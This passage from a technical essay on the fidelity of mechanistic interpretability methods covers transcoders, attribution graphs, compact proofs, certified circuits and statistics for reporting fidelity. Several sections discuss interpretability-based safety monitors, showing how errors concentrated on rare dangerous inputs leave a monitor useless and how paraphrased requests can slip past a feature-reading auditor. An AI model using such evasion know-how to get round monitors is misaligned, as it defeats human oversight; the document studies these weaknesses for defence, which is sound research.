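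$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'},$$

which adds up contributions from the features of that layer and every earlier one.

### How often the replacement gives the same answer

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

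They then replaced all the research model's MLPs with the transcoder and left attention unchanged. This replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. To exclude trivial cases, they used only prompts that the original completes correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The test involves no interventions, so even full agreement would not show that the two models compute their outputs in the same way.

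An error of 11.5% can change half of the answers because errors build up when one approximate layer feeds another. The transcoder was trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model, its own earlier errors have already altered its inputs.

### An exact match on one prompt

Half is too low for a reliable explanation, so Ameisen and colleagues make a corrected copy for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt $p$, record the transcoder's error at every layer and token, and add it back as a constant. On any input $q$, the corrected output of a layer is

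$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell}(q)+\big[\,y^{\ell}(p)-\hat{y}^{\,\ell}(p)\,\big].$$

When $q$ is the prompt itself, the two reconstructions cancel and leave $y^{\ell}(p)$, the original output. The corrected model also freezes the attention patterns (which tokens draw information from which) and the scaling factors used to normalise activations, so it reproduces every activation and output of the original on that prompt.

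This exact match is not evidence that the features are right. A transcoder whose features never switched on would also match, because the error terms would supply the entire output. It also isn't evidence about other prompts, because the error terms are constants that are correct only where the transcoder makes the same errors. Adding them doesn't make the transcoder itself more accurate.

The correction does provide a model simple enough to draw. With attention and scaling frozen, the influence of one feature on a later one is the earlier feature's strength multiplied by a fixed weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of these influences. Ameisen and colleagues draw the influences as an attribution graph, with nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible answers. A full graph can have millions of connections, so they remove the least influential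 parts. This usually cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.

Error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so a researcher who traces an answer back to an error node can't go any further. Two scores measure how serious this is. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come directly from error nodes, with influential nodes counting for more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", the graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37.

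Cross-layer transcoders do better on the second score partly because their paths are shorter and have fewer points where an error can enter. But the shorter paths may be wrong. On a prompt about capital cities, the per-layer version showed a chain of seven steps in which features for Copenhagen strengthened one another, and the cross-layer version reduced it to features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model uses such a chain, their graph misrepresents it.

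Because attention is frozen, the graph also can't show why the model attends to a particular word. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this output to the earlier "Sally" but misses the interesting part of the computation, which is that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it.

### Changing a feature in the original model

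Experiments are therefore needed to check whether the graph describes the original model. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku completes "36+59=" and found two main routes. One works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, and the other estimates the sum's approximate size. To test this, they reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features in the original model, keeping their normal strength. Haiku then answered 98 instead of 95, which keeps the tens digit but has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the "ends in 9" features should give 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. The graph correctly separates the two routes but describes the last-digit route only approximately.

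Tests like this provide weaker evidence than they seem to. If a graph shows feature A strengthening B and B strengthening C, suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B because the direct link is a fixed calculation, so only the effect on C is informative. Ameisen and colleagues also tried interventions over several ranges of layers and usually reported the range with the largest effect. They often had to push features well below zero before the answer changed, probably because the features capture only part of a mechanism.

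They also ran broader tests on 20 prompts, switching off each feature in turn and measuring the change in every later feature. The graph's ranking of these effects had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In a stricter test, they made the same change in the corrected model and the original and compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), and the squared error was about 40% of the size of the change. As the discrepancies compounded, the predicted direction gradually became less accurate, and the predicted size could be wildly wrong many layers later. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though they reconstruct activations better.

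Attention stayed frozen in both models, so these figures exclude any effects of the original model attending to different tokens. They support claims about one or two steps of a computation much better than claims about a long chain of steps.

### Better transcoders

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, have replicated and extended circuit tracing, and later work has tried to reduce the error. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. They measured error as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared error divided by the average squared distance of the true output from its mean. A transcoder that always predicted the mean would score 100%.

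When they allowed ten active features per layer, the error averaged 27.6%, but it was under 4% in the last layer and above 40% in layers 15 to 19. They then let the layers share a total of 360 active features, so that harder layers could use more. The average error fell to 27.1%, compared with 32.2% for the type of transcoder Anthropic had used. In layers 15 to 19, the improvement was at most 1.6 percentage points. The remaining error in these layers is a problem because, in the models Ameisen and colleagues studied, the middle layers contained the more abstract features.

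Lower reconstruction error doesn't always make the output more faithful. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons of an MLP, around 50 per token, and trained a single linear map to adjust the result. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, this replacement left far more variance unexplained than transcoders did, yet its predictions were closer to the original model's. The same was true in other models. The comparison favours the sparsified MLP, since its linear map was trained partly on the original model's predictions and standard transcoders aren't. Even so, it shows that some of what a transcoder reconstructs has little effect on the output.

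They also examined 13 published transcoders and found that many features are close copies of single neurons. In late layers, these often make up about half of all feature activity. They tend to reappear after retraining from a different random start, while the other features vary more. A feature that depends on the random start may be easy to interpret but, like a parasite feature, a poor guide to what the network uses. But transcoders did capture some things that neurons did not. For 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself, compared with almost none for neurons.

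### Taking the weights apart

Transcoders imitate a network's layers using different components. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the network's own weights into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. On any given text, only a few pieces should be necessary, and the rest should be removable in any combination.

The requirement about combinations prevents the pieces from forming a lookup table. Without it, someone could build a separate piece for each text that reproduces the network's output on that text, and declare all the others unnecessary. Each explanation would then match the network's output perfectly. Such pieces fail the requirement because they interfere with one another once other pieces are partly switched on.

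Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to all 24 weight matrices in the four layers of a small language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. They measured the loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the actual next token, and found the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

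| Pieces switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Necessary pieces only (range over several cutoffs) | 2.94–3.02 | 8–12% |

The last column shows that a rise in loss of only 0.01 is equivalent to undoing 18% of the training, because a model improves very slowly towards the end. A model with only the necessary pieces performs like one that stopped training about a tenth of the way through.

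A computer search for the most damaging mixture of supposedly unnecessary pieces gave much worse results. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such a search is necessary, because it can exploit combinations that no researcher would try, but they want more resistance than this.

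An explanation that ignores these mixtures can miss most of the pieces involved in a prediction. In one case, the model correctly predicts a closing angle bracket after "< u , v" with a probability of 55%. A set of 14 pieces is enough to predict the bracket when everything else is off, but it fails completely when the search chooses how strongly to switch on the rest. A set trained to withstand a brief search has 158 pieces. The smaller set does contain some of the main pathways.

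### Training a network that is easier to explain

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI avoid the reconstruction error by training new models with most of the weights forced to zero. They trained the models on Python code, and in the sparsest ones only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, and a researcher can follow them directly.

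They tested 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a typical probability of about 86%. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The quotation-mark circuit has only 12 nodes and 9 connections.

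Explaining a sparse model directly involves no replacement error, but the explanation applies only to that model, which takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary one of similar ability. To explain existing networks, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer one, with learned translations between their activations. They then changed the sparse model's variable for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. These two hand-picked examples show that the approach is possible, but they don't establish that the sparse model computes in the same way as the ordinary one.

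### Which figures can be compared

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a transcoder replacement for the small model Qwen3-0.6B chose the same token as the original 98.7% of the time, compared with 50% for Anthropic's replacement. That study used 50 prompts for each stage of the memory tasks it investigated, while the Anthropic researchers had removed easy prompts. Both percentages measure the same thing, but the prompts were so different that the results don't show which replacement is better.

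| Study | What was replaced | Result | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | All MLPs in an 18-layer model | Same next token on 50% of prompts | Varied text that the original completes correctly but with under 80% confidence |
| *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* | MLPs in Qwen3-0.6B | Same next token 98.7% of the time | Prompts from the study's own tasks |
| Zhuo and colleagues | None during the measurement; 36 MLP outputs reconstructed | 27% of variance unexplained | Text like the training data, without outlier tokens |
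| Bushnaq and colleagues | 24 weight matrices in a four-layer model | Loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94–3.02 | Held-out general text |
| Gao and colleagues | None; a new model | Circuits 16 times smaller at equal loss | 20 simple Python tasks |

Unexplained variance and agreement on the next token aren't interchangeable either. Zhuo and colleagues reconstruct each layer from the original model's own activations, so errors in one layer never reach the next. They also discard tokens with extremely large activations, nearly all of which are the first token in a text. Their 27% is therefore the error when layers are reconstructed separately, on fairly typical tokens. If a model ran on these reconstructions, the errors would also compound from layer to layer.

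How much of the model is replaced matters just as much. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier result in which replacing the activations of a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features reduced performance to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. Their own figure is similar, at 8% to 12%, but they replaced every layer of a far smaller model.

Graph scores depend on the model and the prompts. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports 20% to 30% unexplained variance for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with a replacement score of 0.8. The Qwen transcoder has a similar error but a replacement score of only 0.62 on 100 prompts chosen to be non-trivial.

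Comparisons within one study are safer because the network and inputs stay the same, but how the models rank can still depend on the measure. Among the four transcoders that Zhuo and colleagues compared, the one with the most unexplained variance had the second-best replacement score. It used more features, which gave influence more paths that avoided the error nodes.

### What a low average can hide

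Suppose a replacement model omits a computation that matters for one token in 10,000, and the loss on that token rises by 10, which makes the right answer about 22,000 times less likely. The average loss rises by only 0.001. A replacement model could therefore omit a computation that detects a rare kind of dangerous request, and nobody would notice from the average loss.

Unexplained variance has the same weakness. It also weights errors by their size, regardless of their effect on the answer, so dropping a small signal that determines the answer in rare cases barely worsens a transcoder's score. The simplified bracket networks that failed on unfamiliar nesting patterns had lost such signals.

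Ameisen and colleagues describe a real case in which Haiku refuses to write a program that searches for passwords, after a request with scrambled capitals and spelling. In the graph for this prompt, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace what triggered the refusal. The transcoder was trained on little text of this kind, but disguised requests are among the inputs that a safety researcher would most want to understand.

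Critics also doubt the features themselves. Gao and colleagues warn that circuits built from learned features may partly reflect the researchers' choice of features. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a replacement model built from different components can learn a different internal structure from the network's, and they found that larger transcoders kept splitting features into narrower ones. In a similar result, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found that no single feature was active on all twelve. They accept that even a transcoder with no error on its training data could compute its results differently from the network.

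They reply that an attribution graph is a source of hypotheses, which researchers then test in the original model. This is a good answer for the parts of a mechanism that the graph shows. For example, the evidence for the two routes in Haiku's addition comes from interventions on Haiku itself, so it doesn't depend on the transcoder's average error.

A good hypothesis can also predict behaviour on new inputs. One circuit that Gao and colleagues found averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text to determine whether the model closes one bracket or two. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

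The reply is weaker when applied to what the graph leaves out. An error node gives researchers no hypothesis to test, because it doesn't indicate what to change or what effect to expect. They would have to find the mechanism for the disguised request some other way.

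## How much fidelity is enough, and what does more of it cost?

The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of about a fifth, yet researchers used graphs built from it to find the two routes Haiku uses for addition. Another graph from the same transcoder did not help identify what triggered a refusal. How much fidelity is enough therefore depends on what the explanation is for, much as emulator developers came to use different standards for players and archivists.

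### What each use can tolerate

Suggesting hypotheses is the use that requires the least fidelity, provided someone tests them on the original network. A wrong hypothesis then wastes only one experiment. If one hypothesis in five is right and each experiment takes an hour, finding a real mechanism takes about five hours, far less time than searching millions of neurons.

Predicting typical behaviour requires a low average error on the inputs that come up in practice. It matters little which inputs the abstraction gets wrong, as long as the failures are rare and none is severe.

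Someone who wants to edit a behaviour only needs the explanation to be right about the interventions that the edit makes. The explanation can also be considerably less faithful if the editor runs the edited network and checks that the behaviour has changed and others haven't. Whether an explanation is good enough depends on the kind of edit. The false carry variable in Llama's addition would work for forcing a particular answer, because swapping it changed the answer almost every time, but not for disabling carrying, because the model added nearly as well without it.

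An abstraction used to watch for a rare failure must have low error on the rare inputs where that failure occurs, which contribute almost nothing to the average error. If the abstraction is used to guarantee behavior, the limit on its error must hold for every permitted input, so a single counterexample breaks the guarantee.

### The same 1% in two places

Suppose a company uses an explanation of its language model as a monitor that raises an alarm when the internal variables indicate a dangerous answer. Out of a million requests, 10,000 would lead to a dangerous answer. The monitor is wrong on 1% of requests, which is also 10,000.

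| | Errors spread evenly | Errors all on dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Dangerous requests caught | 9,900 | 0 |
| False alarms | 9,900 | 0 |
| Errors expected in 1,000 random tests | 10 | 10 |
| Errors expected in 1,000 tests on dangerous requests | 10 | 1,000 |

The monitor in the last column never raises an alarm, so it is no more useful than having no monitor. Random testing can't distinguish it from the other monitor, whose errors are evenly spread. Even with evenly spread errors, half of the alarms are false, because harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones.

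In general, if a class of inputs makes up a share $q$ of the total and the overall error rate is $\varepsilon$, the error rate within the class can be as high as

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{q}\right).$$

Suppose the dangerous requests are one in 10,000, and the company wants to miss at most 1% of them. If it relies on the overall error rate alone, that rate has to be below one in a million. Confirming this would take about three million random tests without a failure. About 300 tests on dangerous requests without a failure would also be enough, but the company would need 300 such requests and may never have seen one.

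### Covering more inputs with several simple models

When an explanation fits only some inputs, a researcher can accept the lower score, apply the explanation only to those inputs, or look for a second explanation that fits the rest. Pîslar and colleagues developed a way to choose among these options.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, until it solved the task perfectly. They then wrote seven high-level models with one intermediate variable each: a single number, the sum of two, or the sum of all three. They could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, no partial sum fitted perfectly, but X + Y fitted better than the other pairs, probably because the network processes its input from left to right and has already processed X when it reaches Y.

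The explanation whose only variable is the total, the final answer, fitted perfectly in every layer. That fit shows little, because the explanation leaves out the whole calculation, and Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model for this reason.

A combined model divides the inputs into groups and uses a different high-level model for each. For example, a network might add X + Y first when X is at most 3, add Y + Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and add all three at once when X is larger. Inputs that fit no informative model are assigned to the trivial model. The combined model's strength is the share of inputs that have an informative model, and its faithfulness is its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

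To group the inputs, Pîslar and colleagues try swaps between every pair under each candidate model, as in bucketing. For each candidate, they rank the inputs by how well their swaps succeed and add them to a group in that order, stopping before the group's IIA falls below a chosen threshold. They assign the largest group to its candidate, then repeat the process on the remaining inputs until none are left or no candidate fits.

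The second task was to evaluate logical formulas such as NOT (X AND NOT Y), with 64 possible inputs. In layer 10, one model tracked X, and another tracked X after applying any NOT attached to it. With no failed swaps allowed, each covered at most half of the inputs alone, but together they covered 75%. Another pair covered 88%, although neither model reached 50% alone. Lowering the threshold to 80% let every model cover all the inputs, so combining them gained nothing. The addition task showed the same pattern in layer 7, where combinations helped only at thresholds of 90% and above.

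When the answer is true or false, a single model with a faithfulness of 80% predicts about 80% of swaps correctly, but its user doesn't know which ones. A model that is exact on half of the inputs gets only about 75% right if its user guesses the rest, but the user knows which predictions to trust. With the same guessing, the 88% combination would get 94% right.

These figures look better than they should, however, because the procedure tests swaps only within a group and chooses the groups using the same swaps that determine the score. It also produces a list of inputs rather than a rule for assigning a new input to a group. Strength counts inputs regardless of how much each model explains. In the addition task, the model that tracks only X counts as informative even though it leaves out the addition entirely.

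### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Even many successful swaps can't guarantee anything about untested inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of a network to prove a minimum value for its accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs.

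The obvious way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every input. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works, but the compute needed grows exponentially with the length of the input.

The short explanation of these networks is that their single attention head pays much more attention to larger numbers (about 3.4 times more for each increase of one) and copies the number it attends to most. Because attention produces a weighted average, the proof can be shorter. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 20, and the other two are 7 and 31. If the network is right whenever 50 and 20 appear with two 7s or two 31s, it is also right with one of each, because the mixed case lies between those two. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers.

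Gross and colleagues shortened the proof further by treating all sufficiently small numbers together and assuming the worst about them.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations, roughly | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers together | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

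The first step cuts the compute needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next step cuts compute by only a factor of 16 and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. Other strategies that needed similar compute gave guarantees ranging from 67.5% down to practically zero.

The choice of proof doesn't change the networks' accuracy. The guarantee falls because a proof has to use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. The correction in the last two rows shows how a small piece of knowledge can raise the guarantee. Suppose one quantity is 0 when $y=0$ and 10 when $y=1$, and a second is 10 when $y=0$ and 0 when $y=1$. Their sum is always 10, but a proof that takes the minimum of each separately can guarantee only 0. If the proof moves the part of the second quantity that depends on $y$ into the first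 before taking the minimum, it recovers the 10. In the networks, this kind of correction doubled the guarantee for the same amount of computation.

Among proofs of the same length, better explanations also gave better guarantees. One group of proofs assumes that the attention a number receives depends only on its size. Networks that came closer to satisfying this assumption tended to have higher guaranteed accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

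### Why small errors ruin a proof

The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying several matrices. Gross and colleagues could simplify the final product with little error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was useless.

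If 10,000 errors are each +1 or −1 at random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 100 in size. But without information about their signs, a proof has to allow for a total of 10,000. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors in a network cancel. If so, understanding the main mechanism better won't solve this problem.

Depth makes it worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, which reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the limit on the error after layer $l$, then

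$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+t_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference and $t_l$ is the new error it adds. If every layer could double a difference, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to about 41 after 12 layers, even if no layer added any error of its own.

The new error arises partly because several features act on the same neuron, while the proof handles them one at a time. In a model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for 30% of the total strength on average. A training penalty moved this share closer to what the proof needs, raising it to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss, and to 80% with an increase of about 20%. But so far the method gives meaningful limits only for a single MLP layer, not for the whole model.

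### The error has to be smaller than the margin

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to resolve a conflict between explanations. They studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Five objects can be arranged in 120 ways, so a network has 14,400 possible input pairs.

For each trained network, they build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. They calculate the margin $m(x)$ by which the idealised network prefers the right answer on input $x$. They also calculate a limit $e(x)$ on how much the differences between the two networks could reduce that margin. The real network must be right whenever

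$$m(x)>e(x).$$

This means that an explanation's error is harmless if it is smaller than the margin, at least for someone who wants to guarantee the output. The proof also shows which inputs the guarantee covers, which an average score can't do.

Wu and colleagues' explanation implies that every input has the same margin, so a single run of the idealised network is enough to find it. The whole check took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for running every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, but for about half it guaranteed nothing. In many of those, Wu and colleagues found specific ways the network departs from their explanation. An earlier explanation gave a guarantee of 0% for every network, although intervention experiments had seemed to support it. When Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on a network that couldn't fit the earlier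 explanation, the results still seemed to support it.

A high guarantee is therefore strong evidence for an explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of zero is much weaker evidence against one, because the researcher may have turned a good explanation into a proof with a needlessly loose bound.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) obtained limits of this kind for the MLP, a component that earlier researchers had left unexplained. Their networks add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 59. Each neuron in the MLP acts like a thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate an integral. Yip and colleagues could therefore use standard formulas for the error of such approximations to bound the MLP's error without running every input. They argue that leaving components unexplained matters for safety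 because it gives an attacker more ways to disturb the network.

### Should explanations be useful, guaranteed or exact within limits?

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argues for judging explanations by how well they work on real models, even when the understanding behind them is partial. The best argument for this view is that a practical task can reveal problems that a fidelity score doesn't reveal. When Huang and colleagues used alignments to predict a network's mistakes on altered inputs, some with an IIA close to 1 predicted poorly.

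In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare a prediction without an explanation to an oracle's prophecy, which people can believe only because of something like the oracle's track record. People who trust an explanation only because it has been useful rely on much the same kind of evidence, and there is none for a failure that has never happened. Leo Gao, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's weight-sparse models, makes a related argument for a more ambitious goal. He expects deeper understanding to carry over better when models change.

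Others want worst-case guarantees. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) describe an auditor who reads a model's features to decide whether to block a request. The original wording activates features about growing a pathogen. After a slight paraphrase, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through. For one autoencoder trained on GPT-2, replacing a single word with a synonym left an average overlap of only 37% between the old and new strongest features, and rephrasing the whole sentence left 13%. An attacker can search for wordings that get past the auditor, so a low average error offers little protection.

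Some of this comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of the single-word replacements. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measure how far the autoencoder can depart from the network. They enclose the activations from many paraphrases in a continuous region and use a verifier to calculate an upper bound on the error anywhere inside it. Attacks give a lower bound on the maximum error. Training the autoencoder with the verifier's calculation reduced the proven upper bound for one layer by about 90%, and the autoencoder also used fewer features. But they could still prove survival under paraphrase for only two or three of the 20 strongest features.

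The main objection to waiting for such guarantees is that they don't yet exist for a whole language model. Ladner and Althoff verify one layer at a time, and the regions they can handle are still too small to link the layers. They also point out that even a faithful replacement may have no feature for something dangerous. A proof may also guarantee less than it seems to. The 95.3% guarantee for finding the largest of four numbers is for average accuracy, and it allows about 787,000 wrong answers. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for arguments about the typical case, but those would no longer protect against an attacker.

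A third position is to make explanations exact within stated limits, much as engineers can prove that one routine in a program is safe without proving anything about the rest. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for circuits in small image-recognition networks. They feed the same image to a circuit and the full network, and the circuit passes only if a verifier proves that the two outputs stay within a set distance for every small change to the image. Circuits chosen by testing samples took less than a second to find, but only 9.5% to 46.5% of them passed, depending on the dataset. Finding circuits that always pass took between three and 50 minutes. These circuits were only slightly larger, with about 19 components instead of 16 on one set of photographs, so the extra fidelity required much more computing time but added little complexity.

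Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied a similar method to GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had labeled two of its attention heads as detectors of repeated names. Zhang and colleagues could certify that one head kept its main target under tiny changes to the input on all 60 test sentences, but they could certify this for the other head on only one sentence.

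However, the limits can be too narrow to be useful. Those changes were much smaller than the difference between a word and its nearest neighbor, so the certificate doesn't cover replacing even one word with a synonym. On GPT-2 medium, which is about three times larger, the method certified 41% of cases, while a search for counterexamples suggested that up to 91% might hold. Each case took about 45 minutes.

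For a monitor, exactness on a limited set of inputs still seems the best of these goals, provided that the monitor can detect inputs outside that set. It can then pass those inputs to a person or a slower check instead of treating them as safe. If an explanation covers 88% of requests, the company has to pay for checking the other 12%, but it knows which ones they are.

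## How should an interpretability claim state its limits?

The company with the monitor has to know which requests its explanation covers, and so does anyone who reads a published fidelity score. A score of 99% means little unless readers know which inputs and interventions were tested and how many tests were run. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) sets out a way to report all three, along with a range for the true value.

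### Two distributions to declare

Asiaee defines fidelity as an average over two distributions. The input distribution $D$ is the rule for choosing base inputs, and the intervention distribution $\Pi$ is the rule for choosing what to change inside the network. If $e(x,j)$ is the error on input $x$ under intervention $j$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then fidelity is

$$F=1-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;j\sim\Pi}\big[e(x,j)\big].$$

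When the error is 1 for different outputs and 0 for the same output, $F$ is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

The word "certified" needs some care here. Asiaee certifies an average, whereas Hadad and colleagues certify a circuit for every input in a region.

### How many tests a score needs

Suppose a researcher tries a random sample of swaps and gets an IIA of 0.97. The true value of $F$ is probably a little higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of evaluations. The simplest method uses Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any score between 0 and 1. For a margin of $\pm\varepsilon$ and a probability $\delta$ of missing the true value, it requires

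$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

tests. At 95% confidence, a margin of ±0.01 takes about 18,400 tests, and halving the margin quadruples the number.

That margin applies only to the overall score. If long documents make up 1% of the inputs, about 184 of the 18,400 tests will involve one, and the margin for long documents alone is ±0.10.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a wide margin because it allows for the most variable scores possible. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the margin is still ±0.025. For the same tests, the exact calculation for pass-or-fail results, which is the basis of the earlier rule for rare errors, supports an error rate below about one in a thousand, though it can't show that the explanation never fails.

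The tests also have to be independent. A researcher who tries every ordered pair among 60 prompts gets 3,540 swaps, but if failures depend on the base prompt, those swaps provide only as much evidence as 60 independent tests. Even if no swap fails, the error rate could then be as high as 5%.

### Checking the results early

These calculations assume that the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. In practice, people look at the score after 100 tests, again after 200, and then decide whether to continue. Each look is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. Across ten separate batches, the chance of at least one miss could reach $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. With a running total, the risk grows more slowly because each look reuses the earlier tests. Someone who stops as soon as the score looks good will also tend to stop during a lucky streak.

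A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives an interval after every test, with at least a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true value, so the researcher can look at any time and stop for any reason. The simplest version divides the permitted 5% among all possible looks. The interval after test $n$ gets

$$\delta_n=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2n^2},$$

which is about 3% for the first test, 0.8% for the second and 0.3% for the third. The shares add up to 5% however long the testing lasts. Putting $\delta_n$ into Hoeffding's formula gives wider intervals, so the same margin takes more tests.

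| Margin at 95% confidence | Tests, if fixed in advance | Tests, if the researcher may look at any time |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.10 | 185 | 889 |
| ±0.05 | 738 | about 4,170 |
| ±0.01 | about 18,400 | about 139,000 |

Asiaee also uses a cheaper method based on betting. To rule out a possible error rate $m$, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets before each test on whether the error will be above or below $m$. If $m$ is the true average, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. A gambler who does reach 20 dollars therefore gives the researcher grounds to reject $m$. After $n$ tests the gambler has

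$$K_n(m)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_t(B_t-m)\big),$$

where $B_t$ is the error on test $t$. The bet $\lambda_t$ can depend on earlier results, and Asiaee keeps it between −½ and ½.

Suppose an explanation passes every test and the researcher wants to rule out an error rate of 10%. At the largest permitted bet, each pass multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05, so one dollar grows to more than 20 dollars after 62 tests. When Asiaee compared a network with an exact copy of itself, certifying a fidelity of 0.90 took 64 tests with the betting method and 889 with the simple sequence. The betting method needed two more tests than the minimum of 62 because the gambler starts cautiously.

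A researcher who had fixed the number of tests in advance and used the exact calculation would have needed only 29 tests without a failure. Betting therefore needs fewer tests than the simple sequence but more than an ordinary planned test. Its advantage over the planned test is that the researcher can check the results during testing and decide when to stop. Asiaee tested this with 500 evaluations, checking the results after every ten tests and stopping as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The 95% intervals from betting still contained the true value in 96.6% of the runs.

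### Searching for failures without distorting the score

A researcher who has seen a few failures will want to test more cases like them. But a plain average of those results would make the explanation look worse than it is under the declared distribution. Asiaee corrects for this by reweighting. The researcher draws most interventions from $\Pi$ and a share $\alpha$ from another distribution, $\tilde q$, that favours suspected failures. The result for intervention $j$ then gets the weight

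$$w(j)=\frac{\Pi(j)}{(1-\alpha)\,\Pi(j)+\alpha\,\tilde q(j)}\le\frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

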